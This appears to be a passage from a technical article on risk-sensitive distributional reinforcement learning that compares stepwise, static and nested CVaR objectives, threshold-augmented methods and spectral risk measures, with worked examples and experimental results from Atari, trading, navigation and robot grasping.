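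Gagne and Dayan describe the stepwise agent as abandoning its original plan at this point. But an agent that learns with the risk-greedy operator never makes that plan. Its training targets already assume the action it will take in the second state, so at the start it correctly predicts that it will take the certain 0. It still gets a CVaR of 0 when 0.7 was available.

An agent can stick to the better plan if it adjusts its level of caution during the episode. The second state has a probability of 0.1, so, viewed from the start, it makes up the entire worst tenth of outcomes. To maximise the original CVaR, the agent should therefore compare its options in that state by their means (α = 1) and choose the gamble, which has the higher mean of 0.7.

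### The rule maximises neither objective

Lim and Malik proved that stepwise choice with CVaR can miss either the static or the nested objective, even though it applies the risk score at every step and even when the best policy needs no memory. In the example from Zhou and colleagues, it misses only the static objective, because the nested objective also favours accepting −5 twice.

The proof uses two small tasks. Both involve a try that pays 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise, and a small certain payment ε. The argument works for any level α between p² + ε and p. Here p = 0.3, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.2.

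In one task, the agent has to choose at the start. It can take 0.05, or it can have a try at 1 and, if that fails, one more. Once it has chosen the tries, it has no further decisions to make. Two failures in a row have probability 0.09, so the tries return 0 with probability 0.09 and otherwise 1. The stepwise agent works with this full distribution and finds a CVaR of

(0.09 × 0 + 0.11 × 1) / 0.2 = 0.55

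It therefore chooses the tries, which is also the best policy under the static objective. Under the nested objective, the 0.05 is better. A single try fails with probability 0.3, which is more than 0.2, so the last try has a CVaR of 0. The first try then leads to 0 with probability 0.3 and to 1 with probability 0.7, so its CVaR is also 0.

The other task moves the decision later. The agent always makes the first try. If that fails, the agent can take 0.05 or try again.

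| Choice after a failed try | Return of the episode | Static CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Take 0.05 | 0.05 (probability 0.3) or 1 (0.7) | 0.05 |
| Try again | 0 (0.09) or 1 (0.91) | 0.55 |

When the stepwise agent chooses, another try scores 0, so the agent takes 0.05. Trying again is the best policy under the static objective and scores eleven times as much. Here the stepwise rule matches the nested objective instead.

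Gagne and Dayan show all three criteria diverging in a single task. An agent starts in the top left corner of a grid. It earns 3 if it leaves on the right and loses 2 if it leaves on the left. Each move may also push it down a row, and falling off the bottom costs 15. Moves to the right are twice as likely to go wrong as moves to the left. At α = 0.18, the policies are:

- Under the static objective, the agent heads right from every cell, even in the bottom row. Those cells belong to the worst part of the distribution as seen from the start, so it pays to keep going.
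- Under the nested objective, the agent gives up at once and leaves on the left.
- Under stepwise choice, the agent sets off to the right but turns back if it slips to a lower row.

Gagne and Dayan place the stepwise rule between the other two. That describes its behaviour on this grid, but no theorem guarantees that it always falls between them.

### Many small risks

The examples so far depend on a few sharp gambles. Lim and Malik also tested a task with smooth distributions, where the error arises because independent risks partly cancel. The agent chooses three times in a row between a bold action, whose reward is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a cautious one, with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. The discount factor is 0.9.

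Lim and Malik compared all eight ways of fixing the three actions in advance. Judged from the start, the best plan is three cautious actions at low α and three bold ones at high α, with the switch at around α = 0.625. At the last choice, where only one reward remains, the switch comes at around 0.83. For normal distributions, the switching points can also be calculated directly, because CVaR is then the mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. They are about 0.65 from the start and 0.81 at the last choice.

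The difference arises because the mean grows faster than the standard deviation. Three bold actions have 2.71 times the mean of one but only 1.57 times its standard deviation, since a good reward at one step often offsets a bad one at another. An agent that judges the last reward by itself does not account for this offsetting.

At α = 0.75, the stepwise agent takes the cautious action at the last step. Given that choice, the cautious action also scores slightly better at the second step, and then at the first. The agent therefore takes three cautious actions, for a CVaR of about 1.90. The best fixed plan is three bold actions, which has a CVaR of 2.04.

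### Which scores survive stepwise choice

One might hope that a different risk score would avoid these problems. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, worked out exactly which scores do, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Stepwise choice finds the best policy in every such task only if the score has two properties:

- **Independence.** As in expected utility theory, mixing two returns by chance with the same third return does not reverse their order. The agent needs this because the next state is random, and its choice in one state must not depend on what might have happened in another.
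- **Translation.** Adding the same constant to both returns does not reverse the order either. The agent needs this because it ignores the rewards it has already collected.

CVaR fails the independence test, as an earlier section showed with an agent that prefers B to A at the start but switches to A when it reaches the choice. In such a task, the stepwise agent takes A, although B has the higher CVaR when measured from the start.

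Expected utility satisfies independence but usually fails the translation test. For example, the agent with utility √z prefers A to B only when it has earned little. Once it has earned 96, B's expected utility is about 10.05 and A's is 10, but a stepwise agent ignores the 96 and still takes A.

| Score | Independence | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes |
| CVaR | no | yes |
| Expected value of √z | yes | no |
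| Exponential utility | yes | yes |

Marthe and colleagues proved that the last row is the only addition to the mean, among scores that change smoothly when the distribution does. *Exponential utility* scores a return Z by

(1/λ) · log E[exp(λZ)]

The agent is risk-averse if λ is negative and risk-seeking if it is positive, and the score approaches the mean as λ approaches 0. Stepwise choice works here because exp(λ(R + Z′)) = exp(λR) exp(λZ′), so past rewards only multiply the result by a positive number, which cannot change the order of the options. At λ = −0.1, A scores 4 and B scores 3.8, so the agent prefers A regardless of how much it has already earned or how unlikely it was to face this choice.

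Unlike distortion risk measures, exponential utility has the drawback of depending on the units of reward. If the agent measures the same rewards in units ten times as large, A returns 0.4 and B returns 0 or 1. B now scores 0.49, and the agent prefers it. Discounting rescales later returns in the same way, so with γ below 1 even exponential utility loses its guarantee. An agent can restore the guarantee by changing λ from step to step, but the best action then depends on the time as well as the state.

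Every distortion risk measure satisfies translation, so the independence property is what rules out sampling ranges, the Wang rule and the power rules, leaving only the mean. Learning the whole return distribution does not help, because the proof already assumes the agent knows every distribution exactly. Marthe and colleagues add that older methods can maximise the scores that do work with a single number per action, without distributional learning.

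### What the rule still achieves

These results concern guarantees, so stepwise choice can still do well in a particular task. It agrees with the static objective whenever an episode contains only one decision, made at the start. With CVaR, it also agrees with both objectives at α = 1, where all three criteria use the mean, and in the limit as α approaches 0, where all three use the worst case. In the chain of normal rewards, it picks the best fixed plan at every α below about 0.65 or above about 0.81. Gagne and Dayan fitted the three criteria to the choices of 792 people in a popular two-step laboratory task and found no difference, because the task is too simple to separate them.

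The rule also produces a definite policy in any task with a fixed number of steps, apart from ties. The last choice depends only on the last reward, the choice before it depends on the last choice, and so on back to the start. Each chosen action therefore has the best-scoring remaining return, given how the agent will act afterwards. Zhou and colleagues describe the operator as failing to converge, but in their example the updates settle quickly on accepting −5 twice. That policy is stable, but it solves a different problem from finding the best overall policy. Convergence is not guaranteed in tasks where the agent can return to the same state.

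A designer can therefore call such an agent cautious about the return that remains at each step, but would need separate evidence to say that it maximises the CVaR of the episode. One source is the return distribution that the agent has learned for the initial state, which describes the policy it follows. For a known task and a fixed policy, Marthe and colleagues bound the error in a CVaR calculated from N quantiles by HΔ/(2αN), where H is the number of steps and Δ is the width of the range of possible returns. In a test with 70 steps and 1,000 quantiles, the error grew with H, as in the bound, but was about five times smaller than the bound. A designer who wants a high CVaR can use such estimates, or run episodes, to compare agents with different sampling ranges. The example from Zhou and colleagues shows why the comparison should include the risk-neutral agent.

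Results on larger tasks are mixed. Lim and Malik trained IQN agents on the Atari game *Asterix* for 30 million steps. The agent that chose actions by CVaR at 0.25 had both a lower mean return and a lower CVaR than the risk-neutral agent. They used only three random seeds and caution that longer training might change the outcome, so learning errors may explain the result as much as the action-selection rule does.

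The 2026 edition of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* nevertheless states that drawing fractions from [0, α] "yields a CVaR-optimal policy". A footnote to the same passage states that risk-averse dynamic programming requires a risk measure that breaks down into nested one-step evaluations. Static CVaR does not meet this condition. In the survey's own simulation, an IQN agent managed a stock of goods over ten periods. Its average return in the worst 5% of episodes improved from −57.5 when it chose by the mean to −55.3 when it drew its fractions from [0, 0.05]. But an exactly computed policy that maximises only the mean averaged −51.5 in its worst 5%, so the agent's policy was not CVaR-optimal, although errors in the network probably account for part of the gap.

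## Methods that optimise the risk of the whole episode

An agent can maximise the CVaR of a whole episode if it judges each action by how far the final return is likely to fall below a fixed target. The method rests on a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

CVaR at level α = max over s of { s − (1/α) · E[(s − Z)₊] }

In the formula s − E[(s − Z)₊]/α, Z is the return, s is the *threshold*, and (x)₊ equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so E[(s − Z)₊] is the average shortfall of the return below s. Raising s by a small amount raises the first term by that amount. It also increases the shortfall whenever the return is below s, so the subtracted term grows by F(s)/α times that amount, where F(s) is the probability that the return is at most s. The two effects balance at F(s) = α, so the best threshold is the α-quantile. Action B returns 0 or 10 with equal probability,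 so its best threshold at α = 0.6 is 10. The average shortfall is then 5, and the formula gives 10 − 5/0.6 ≈ 1.67, the same as the average of the worst 60% of returns.

The designer wants the policy with the highest score, and the formula gives each policy's score as the highest value over all thresholds. The two maximisations can be done in either order, so one can first find the policy with the smallest average shortfall for each threshold, then compare thresholds. With the threshold fixed, the problem is to maximise an ordinary average.

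### Adding the threshold to the state

The average shortfall is an expected utility, so it passes the independence test from the previous section. It fails the translation test, because an agent that has already earned 10 needs less from the rest of the episode. Bäuerle and Ott dealt with this in 2011 by adding to the state a number that tracks how much the agent still needs. After a reward r, the threshold becomes

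s′ = (s − r)/γ

Dividing the remainder by γ expresses it in the units of the next step. The state and the remaining threshold form the *augmented state*, and at least one optimal policy depends only on this augmented state.

In the previous section's task with a first reward of 0 or 10, the best policy at α = 0.6 gambles on B after 0 and takes A, a certain 4, after 10. An agent with an initial threshold of 14 does this:

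| First reward | Remaining threshold | Average shortfall with A | Average shortfall with B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 10 | 9 | B |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 2 | A |

The score is 14 − (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0)/0.6 = 6.5, the highest CVaR that any policy achieves in this task.

Remembering past rewards is not enough to optimise the risk of the whole episode. Zhou and colleagues propose values that depend on the whole history and include the rewards already collected. But if the agent still scores this total by CVaR at the original level, the past rewards shift every option by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. In their example, an agent that has lost 10 on the first of two gambles can accept −5 and end with −15, or gamble again and end with 90 (probability 0.9) or −20 (probability 0.1). At α = 0.1, the CVaR is −15 for accepting and −20 for gambling, so the agent still accepts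 −5. An agent that instead minimises its average shortfall from an initial threshold of 90 needs another 100 after the loss. Its average shortfall is 105 if it accepts −5 and 11 if it gambles, so it gambles and achieves the best possible CVaR for the whole episode, 79.

### Choosing the threshold

The threshold also corrects the stepwise rule in Lim and Malik's example at α = 0.2. Under that rule, an agent that has failed in its first try to win 1 takes a certain 0.05 instead of trying again. A second try fails with probability 0.3, so with a threshold of 1 its utility (minus the average shortfall) is −0.3. The certain payment has a utility of −0.95, so the agent tries again. Both tries fail with probability 0.09, so the formula gives 1 − 0.09/0.2 = 0.55 for the episode.

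A different threshold can lead to a different choice:

| Initial threshold | Choice after a failed try | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | take 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.07 | take 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | try again | 0.275 |
| 1 | try again | 0.55 |

As a function of the threshold, the value has two peaks, one at 0.05 and a much higher one at 1, and a local search may stop at the lower one. Lim and Malik describe the method as alternating between finding the best policy for the current threshold and setting the threshold to the α-quantile of that policy's return. If the threshold starts at 0.05, it stays there. The best policy for that threshold takes the certain payment, and its return is 0.05 with probability 0.3, so its 0.2-quantile is again 0.05.

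Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, instead search a grid of thresholds. Lowering the threshold by δ never increases the shortfall, so it lowers the formula's value by at most δ. If the grid covers a wide enough range, the grid point just below the best threshold is therefore almost as good.

### One return distribution for all thresholds

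An agent that learns from experience may have to see the same transition under many thresholds. Lim and Malik avoid this by storing a single return distribution for each state and action, as QR-DQN does, and using the threshold only to choose between actions. At the start of an episode, the agent takes the action with the highest CVaR and sets the threshold to the α-quantile of that action's return. After each reward, it updates the threshold and takes the action with the smallest average shortfall below it. During training, the agent saves the threshold with each transition and uses it to pick the next action for the target by the same rule.

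A single distribution is enough only if the best policy takes the same action in a state whatever threshold the agent arrives with. Otherwise, the distribution mixes returns from different ways of continuing. Lim and Malik assume that there is only one optimal policy and that its action in each state doesn't depend on the threshold. They prove that an agent with the correct return distributions will then follow this policy and, under a further condition, that their operator leaves those distributions unchanged. Whether learning converges to them from any starting point is an open question. It converged in simple tasks, including some where the best policy depends on past rewards.

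Lim and Malik's main test on real data is option trading. The agent holds the right to sell a stock at its initial price and decides each day, for up to 100 days, whether to use it. They fitted a price simulator to ten large American stocks from 2005 to 2015, trained the agents on simulated prices, and tested them on simulated prices and on real ones from 2016 to 2019. Their method achieved a higher CVaR than stepwise choice. The gap was largest at low α, where the risk-neutral agent did badly.

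The task suits the method because it satisfies the assumption that the policy needs no extra memory. Holding the option pays nothing, so the threshold changes only through discounting and can be determined from the number of days left, which is part of the state. The evidence from real prices is weaker than that from the simulator, because each policy faced only ten real episodes per stock and the CVaR at 0.2 depends on the worst two.

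In the *Asterix* experiment from the previous section, the threshold-based agent had more concentrated returns than the risk-neutral and stepwise agents and, overall, a better CVaR at 0.25. Lim and Malik discounted returns with γ = 0.99, so a reward 300 steps into the game counts for about 5% of its value, and the comparison mostly reflects the start of the game.

### Credit at every step

In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the agent receives no reward until the end of the episode, when the shortfall is deducted. Muni and colleagues point out that this gives the agent no feedback along the way, and that the calculation can fail in tasks without a fixed end. The calculation usually starts with a guess at the value of every augmented state and improves it by repeated Bellman updates. If the guess is bounded and there are no rewards along the way, each update multiplies the largest value by at most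 γ, so all values shrink to zero whatever the task. Bäuerle and Ott avoid this by allowing only guesses from a special family of unbounded functions, a restriction that is hard to impose on a neural network.

Muni and colleagues instead reward the agent at each step for reducing the remaining shortfall:

credit = s₊ − (s − r)₊

The discounted credits of an episode add up to (s₀)₊ − (s₀ − Z)₊, where s₀ is the initial threshold. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising the credits minimises the shortfall. With a positive threshold, the agent earns credit for its rewards only until their total reaches the threshold. For example, if s₀ = 14, γ = 1 and the first reward is 10, a second reward of 10 earns a credit of only 4. With a threshold of −20, losses don't reduce the agent's credit until they total more than 20.

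The new update is a contraction on all bounded functions, so repeating it from any bounded initial guess converges to the correct values. If no reward exceeds r_max in absolute value, the return lies within ±r_max/(1 − γ). The threshold only needs to cover this range, because thresholds beyond it lead to the same choices as its endpoints.

A computer still has to round the threshold to a grid. With spacing Δ and rewards that are never positive, Muni and colleagues bound the resulting error in the optimal CVaR by

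γΔ / ((1 − γ)α)

If rewards lie between −1 and 0, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the bound is 90Δ. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires about 18,000 grid points for every state. Rounding in the pessimistic direction gives a lower bound on the optimal CVaR, and the resulting policy achieves at least that value. Rounding the other way gives an upper bound, so a designer can see how much error the grid may have introduced.

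The grid doesn't have to slow down learning, because the next state and the reward don't depend on the threshold. After each transition, the agent can compute what would have happened under every threshold and update all their values at once. Muni and colleagues prove that this form of Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the solution for the grid if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its learning rate in the usual way.

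They tested the method on a simulated robot that receives a penalty of 1 for each move and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes moves in an unintended direction. One training run covered all thresholds, and therefore all risk levels from 0.01 to 1. At low α, the learned policies had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy. Q-learning closely matched the solution computed from the known transition probabilities, except at α between about 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route changes from a short corridor to a longer, safer path. All these experiments stored values in tables, so they don't show how well the method works with neural networks.

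### Valuing good outcomes as well

An agent that maximises only CVaR may stop distinguishing between good outcomes. In the example from Zhou and colleagues, an agent with a threshold of 90 that wins 100 on the first gamble has a remaining threshold of −10. Neither option at the second step can then cause a shortfall, so the agent is indifferent between a certain −5 and a gamble with a mean of 89. Moghimi and Ku (2025) call this kind of problem "blindness to success" in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*.

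An agent that optimises a single CVaR can become indifferent to returns above the CVaR's threshold. Spectral risk measures, which average CVaRs at several levels, can solve this problem. Each CVaR has its own threshold, and fixing all the thresholds gives a utility function made of straight segments that become less steep as the return rises. For half the mean plus half the CVaR at 0.25, the slope is 2.5 below the threshold and 0.5 above it, so the agent still gains from returns above the threshold. In the example, even a small weight on the mean makes the agent gamble again after a win.

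In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku alternate between two steps. The agent first learns return distributions and a policy by quantile regression while the utility function stays fixed. It then updates the thresholds at which the utility function bends, taking them directly from the quantiles of the return at the initial state. An earlier method by Bäuerle and Glauner needed a general-purpose search for this second step. The agent tracks its total discounted reward so far and the current discount factor because the thresholds are values of the total return.

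Moghimi and Ku prove that the score never falls from one round to the next, but not that it reaches the best possible value. For CVaR alone, their procedure is the alternation described above, so if it starts from the policy that takes the certain 0.05, it stays at a CVaR of 0.05 even though 0.55 is achievable. Restarting from several policies would make this less likely.

Moghimi and Ku's actor-critic paper extends the approach to agents that learn from a fixed dataset, which is useful when trial and error would be dangerous. Earlier risk-averse methods for such data mostly applied a risk measure at each step. Moghimi and Ku report consistently better results than existing risk-sensitive methods, with and without a fixed dataset. Some of their agents use deterministic policies, because random actions can make a risk-averse agent perform worse.

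### Dynamic programming with whole distributions

Ávila Pires and colleagues ask more generally which scores an agent can maximise if it knows the return distribution in every augmented state. They score the return minus the threshold, so the agent no longer ignores past rewards and the translation condition falls away. Two conditions remain for tasks with a fixed number of steps:

- If one set of return distributions scores at least as high as another in every augmented state, it must also do so when chance decides which of those states the agent starts in.
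- Multiplying two returns by γ must not reverse their order.

If a score fails either condition, there is a task in which greedy choice is suboptimal. Every expected utility meets both conditions when rewards are not discounted. The shortfall still meets them under discounting, but many others do not. For discounted tasks without a fixed end, the guarantees also require that the score not change abruptly when the distribution changes slightly. CVaR fails the first condition even with an augmented state, so an agent optimising CVaR has to use the shortfall with a well-chosen initial threshold.

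To test the idea with a neural network, Ávila Pires and colleagues built DηN, a version of QR-DQN that takes the threshold as a second input. In a small grid world, one cell gives a reward of 1 and another gives 3, but the agent can reach the second only by crossing a cell that gives −2 half the time. DηN went to the safe cell at low α and to the other more often as α rose. However, even an extremely cautious agent gains less than 0.01 by avoiding the crossing, because an unlucky crossing still leaves a return of about 1.

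Some episodes returned 0, a poor result at any risk level. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimates. If the chosen threshold is below all the estimated returns, no action appears to cause a shortfall, so the agent acts at random. Their largest experiment, on the game *Pong*, aimed to reach a specified discounted score, not to control risk. The average result was within about 0.25 of each target from −4 to 2, but it was only 2.26 for a target of 4. The agent succeeded only when the researchers relabelled its stored experience with other thresholds, a technique similar to Muni and colleagues' updates.

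Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz (2025), in *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation*, do not use the threshold. The state of their planning problem is the joint probability distribution of the agent's current state and its total reward so far. An action is a rule that specifies what the agent does for every combination of state and total reward. The current distribution and the rule together determine the next distribution, and the planner scores only the final one.

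In the example with two tries, the planner accounts for both the 70% chance that the agent has earned 1 and the 30% chance that it has failed. It compares the two rules by their effect on the whole distribution. Trying again gives a CVaR of 0.55 and the other rule gives 0.05, so the planner chooses trying again.

The approach works for any score that changes continuously with the probabilities, in tasks with finitely many steps, states and actions. Planning is difficult because the planner has to work with distributions over every combination of state and reward total, which makes 500 combinations for 10 states and 50 possible totals. The agent needs only its state, the step number and its total reward so far to carry out the finished plan.

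Together with the result of Marthe and colleagues for tasks without augmentation, this gives the following requirements:

| Score of the whole return | What the agent tracks besides the state and step number | What the designer must still search for |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | nothing | nothing |
| Exponential utility, no discounting | nothing | nothing |
| CVaR | the remaining threshold | the initial threshold |
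| Spectral risk measure | total reward so far | one threshold for each CVaR level |
| Any continuous score, in finite tasks | total reward so far | a plan over distributions |

### Why the upper-tail mean is harder

The average of the best share w of returns has a similar formula, but with a minimum:

upper-tail mean = min over s of { s + (1/w) · E[(Z − s)₊] }

The policy should maximise this score, but the formula minimises over thresholds, so the order of the two operations matters. If the agent could choose its policy after seeing the threshold, it might appear to do better than any single action can.

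Suppose w = 0.2, and the agent chooses between a guaranteed return of 5 and a 10% chance of 10. Both score 5. For a fixed threshold s, the agent prefers the guaranteed 5 if s is below about 4.44 and the gamble if s is above that. Taking the better action at each threshold and then minimising over thresholds gives 7.22, where the two actions tie.

An agent can reach 7.22 only by choosing at random. If it takes the certain 5 with probability 1/9 and the gamble otherwise, its return is 10 with probability 0.089 and 5 with probability 0.111. These outcomes make up exactly the best fifth of the distribution, and their average is 7.22. A mixture of two policies can score higher than both because the upper-tail mean is the smallest of a family of averages, one for each threshold. Under CVaR, which is the largest of such a family, a mixture never scores higher than the better policy.

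Ávila Pires and colleagues state that minimising over thresholds gives the optimal value, and that dynamic programming can produce a policy that comes close to it. In this example, the policy comes close only if the agent breaks the tie in the right proportion. Always breaking the tie the same way gives 5, and breaking it with a fair coin gives 6.25.

In the DηN paper's own grid-world test, the agent took the riskiest path when w was 0.1 or lower. If the first gamble on that path failed, the agent could no longer reach the threshold, so all actions scored the same and it moved at random. The CVaR agent is similarly indifferent between actions, but after a win.

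### The decomposition that fails

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the risk level instead of the threshold. They treated CVaR as the lowest mean an imagined opponent can produce by raising probabilities by at most a factor of 1/α. For a fixed policy, this can be calculated step by step. At each step, the opponent divides the worst share α of outcomes among the next states, which sets a new CVaR level for each. Chow and colleagues then let the agent choose the best action for each state and level.

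The order of choices again causes the problem. Suppose α = 0.5 and an agent can enter a lottery that leads to either a guaranteed 5 or a choice between A and B, with equal probability.

| Choice after entering | Return of the episode | CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 or 5, equally likely | 4 |
| B | 0 (probability 0.25), 5 (0.5) or 10 (0.25) | 2.5 |

The best possible CVaR after entering is therefore 4. In the step-by-step calculation, the opponent has to commit to a level for the state with the choice before the agent picks an action. At level 1, the agent would pick B, whose mean is 5. At level 0.5, it would pick A. The opponent does best at level 5/6, where A and B both score 4, and the calculation gives

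5/6 × 4 + 1/6 × 5 ≈ 4.17

No policy achieves this. In the real problem, the agent fixes its policy first and the opponent responds to it. If the agent could also take a guaranteed 4.1 at the start, following the calculation would lead it to enter the lottery, although it can get at most 4 there. A finer grid of risk levels wouldn't help, because the calculation here is exact.

Moghimi and Ku, like Muni and colleagues, credit Hau and colleagues (2023) with showing that the decomposition does not reliably find the best policy. It remains valid once a policy is fixed, and Moghimi and Ku use it to describe how the risk level of a finished policy changes during an episode.

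### Nested objectives as the alternative

A designer can avoid thresholds and augmented states by choosing a nested objective. The best values then satisfy a Bellman equation of the usual form:

D(s, a) = CVaR[ R + γ · max over a′ of D(S′, a′) ]

Here s is again the state, and S′ is the next state. Lim and Malik note that the corresponding update is a contraction. The agent doesn't need to record past rewards or search over thresholds. It also never reaches a state where its earlier plan looks wrong, which can happen with static CVaR.

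Nested CVaR is hard to interpret and can be far too cautious or too optimistic. It also depends on how often the agent acts. Suppose the total reward of a day is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. If the day is a single step, CVaR at 0.25 subtracts about 12.7 from the mean. If the agent acts 100 times and each reward is independent with a standard deviation of 1, the nested objective subtracts about 1.27 at every step, or 127 in total. The static objective still subtracts 12.7, because the distribution of the day's total has not changed. A designer using the nested objective would therefore have to choose a new risk level after speeding up the agent's control loop. Moghimi and Ku add that actor-critic methods need a model of the transition probabilities to improve a policy under a nested objective, because they have to reweight those probabilities.

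The static objective suits a task in which only the final total matters, such as a trading account judged once a year. An agent following it may gamble after a loss, because the episode is already among the worst tenth of episodes. Someone who must justify every decision by the remaining risks, such as a doctor whose patient has got worse, may find that reason unacceptable and prefer a nested objective despite its caution.

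## Setting the range in training or at deployment

A designer can make a trained IQN agent more cautious by narrowing its sampling range, without changing the network. This is much of the appeal of stepwise choice for robots and vehicles. But the network's estimates reflect the choices the agent made during training, so they may be inaccurate once the agent starts choosing more cautiously.

### Four set-ups

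Researchers have combined training and deployment in four main ways:

- **Neutral training, narrow range at deployment.** The agent averages all quantiles while it learns and only the lowest ones afterwards.
- **One range throughout.** The agent uses the same narrow range to act, to choose the next action in its training targets, and at deployment.
- **A range drawn anew each episode.** The agent trains with a random level α and uses the range [0, α] until the episode ends. An operator picks the level at deployment.
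- **A range adapted during an episode.** A rule changes the level from step to step, usually in a network trained in one of the other ways.

Suppose an agent can take a certain return of 3 or move to a state with two actions. Action A always returns 4, and action B returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. With no discounting and the range [0, 0.25] at deployment, the agent should move on and take A.

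| Training | Learned return of moving on | Score over [0, 0.25] | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 or 10, equally likely | 0 | the certain 3 |
| [0, 0.25] throughout | 4 for certain | 4 | move on |
| Level drawn each episode | 4 (probability 5/6), 0 (1/12) or 10 (1/12) | 2.7 | the certain 3 |

The neutrally trained network has learned the return distribution for moving on and then taking B. The deployed agent would take A instead, which the network's estimates don't account for. The training data also come mostly from states that a neutral agent visits, so the estimates may be poor in other states that a cautious agent reaches.

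If the agent uses the same range of the return distribution in training and at deployment, its estimates match its later behaviour. However, the agent gathers little data on the actions it avoids, and a designer cannot make it risk-neutral later just by widening the range.

When the level varies between episodes, the agent takes A if α is below 5/6 and B otherwise. A network that does not receive the level as an input learns a mixture of the return distributions for these two choices, which is wrong for every level. Adding the level as an input would fix this, but the network would have to learn a different return distribution for each level.

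An adaptive range adds another mismatch, because the estimates do not account for later changes of level. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier navigation methods for giving agents little practice in making a series of decisions while the level changes.

### Caution added after neutral training

Zhang and colleagues tested the first set-up on a simulated boat that has to reach a goal among obstacles and whirlpools. The boat can detect obstacles up to about 10 metres ahead with sonar, but it cannot sense the currents. The easy setting has 6 obstacles and 4 whirlpools, and the hard setting has 10 obstacles and 8 whirlpools. They trained an ordinary IQN agent to be risk-neutral, narrowed its range afterwards, and ran each version on 150 layouts per setting. The table shows how often the boat reached the goal, with their own method, PAIQN, for comparison.

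| Choice at deployment | IQN, easy | IQN, hard | PAIQN, easy | PAIQN, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.25] | 30.7% | 17.3% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| [0, 0.5] | 54.7% | 43.3% | 94.7% | 82.7% |
| [0, 0.75] | 92.0% | 67.3% | 96.7% | 81.3% |
| [0, 1] | 92.7% | 73.3% | 96.0% | 82.7% |
| PAIQN's worst-case weights | – | – | 97.3% | 86.7% |

IQN did worse with every narrower range than with the full range. PAIQN still worked with [0, 0.5] but failed almost completely with [0, 0.25]. With that range, it hit an obstacle or left the permitted area in 90.7% of runs in the hard setting and ran out of time in only 0.7%.

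PAIQN also roughly fits the first set-up. The random part of its training weights shrinks to about 1% of the total after 500,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, this part's effect on the mean values disappears in the limit. Training therefore starts out more varied and ends close to risk-neutral.

That varied start seems to matter more than the worst-case weights used afterwards. In the hard setting with the full range, PAIQN succeeded in 14 more runs out of 150 than IQN. The worst-case weights added only six more successes, which could easily be chance. The researchers describe no repeated training runs, so even the larger difference may partly reflect one network happening to train unusually well or badly.

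*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* used the same set-up in an inventory simulation, with better results. A shop holds up to 15 units and orders up to 5 in each of ten periods. Demand averages 3 units in most periods but 10 in about one period in five. The survey trained ten IQN networks neutrally for 50,000 episodes each, then tested each for another 50,000 episodes with the full range and with [0, 0.05].

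| Policy | Mean return | Mean of the worst 5% | Mean of the worst 1% | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQN, [0, 1] | 34.9 | −57.5 | −98.0 | 3.21 |
| IQN, [0, 0.05] | 36.4 | −55.3 | −97.8 | 2.99 |
| Exact neutral policy | 40.4 | −51.5 | −95.6 | 2.56 |

The narrow range improved the tail, as intended, but it also raised the mean. A cautious agent cannot achieve a higher mean than a neutral one if the estimates are correct, so the neutral IQN agent must have been making mistakes that the narrow range partly offset. The difference in means is less than two standard errors and may also be partly due to chance.

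The orders support this reading. Narrowing the range led to smaller orders, closer to those of the exact policy, especially when stock was already high. An agent guarding against demand spikes should probably order more, because an extra unit during a shortage is worth 13 (5 from the sale and 8 from avoiding the penalty for unmet demand), while it costs 2 to order and 1 per period to store. The shop pays even for units it has no room to store, so large orders when stock is high are often wasteful under any risk attitude. Correcting the neutral agent's errors completely would have improved the worst 5% by 6.0, compared with 2.2 from narrowing the range.

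### One rule throughout

The first experiments with IQN, in 2018, used the same rule for training and acting. Dabney and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games: *Asterix*, *Assault*, *Breakout*, *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Q\*bert* and *Space Invaders*. They compared the agents by average score, which doesn't show whether a risk-averse agent had fewer bad games.

Both risk-averse rules they tested clearly beat the neutral agent in *Asterix* and *Assault*. The more cautious one, CVaR(0.1), did somewhat worse in *Q\*bert* and *Space Invaders*. The risk-seeking rule, Wang(1.5), never beat the neutral agent and did significantly worse in three games. CPW(0.71), which underweights both tails when used as a sampling map, performed almost the same as neutral choice. The researchers had expected the risk-seeking agents to explore more, but the differences they saw did not always fit their expectations.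 The advantage in *Asterix* did not appear in Lim and Malik's shorter test, where CVaR(0.25) lowered the mean.

Experiments in robotic grasping support the risk-averse rules more strongly. In *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping*, Bodnar, Li and colleagues (2019) added quantile estimates to QT-Opt, a system that learns to use camera images to pick objects out of a bin. They trained a separate network for each rule. For the tests on real robots, all the networks learned from the same 559,642 recorded episodes, and seven robots then made 210 attempts with each network.

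| Rule | Success in simulation | Success on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt, no distribution | 90.3% | 70.0% |
| Neutral | 92.8% | 82.0% |
| CVaR(0.4) | 93.8% | 85.2% |
| Power(−2) | 95.0% | 83.8% |
| Wang(−0.75) | 94.2% | 87.6% |
| Wang(0.75), seeking | 89.8% | 78.1% |

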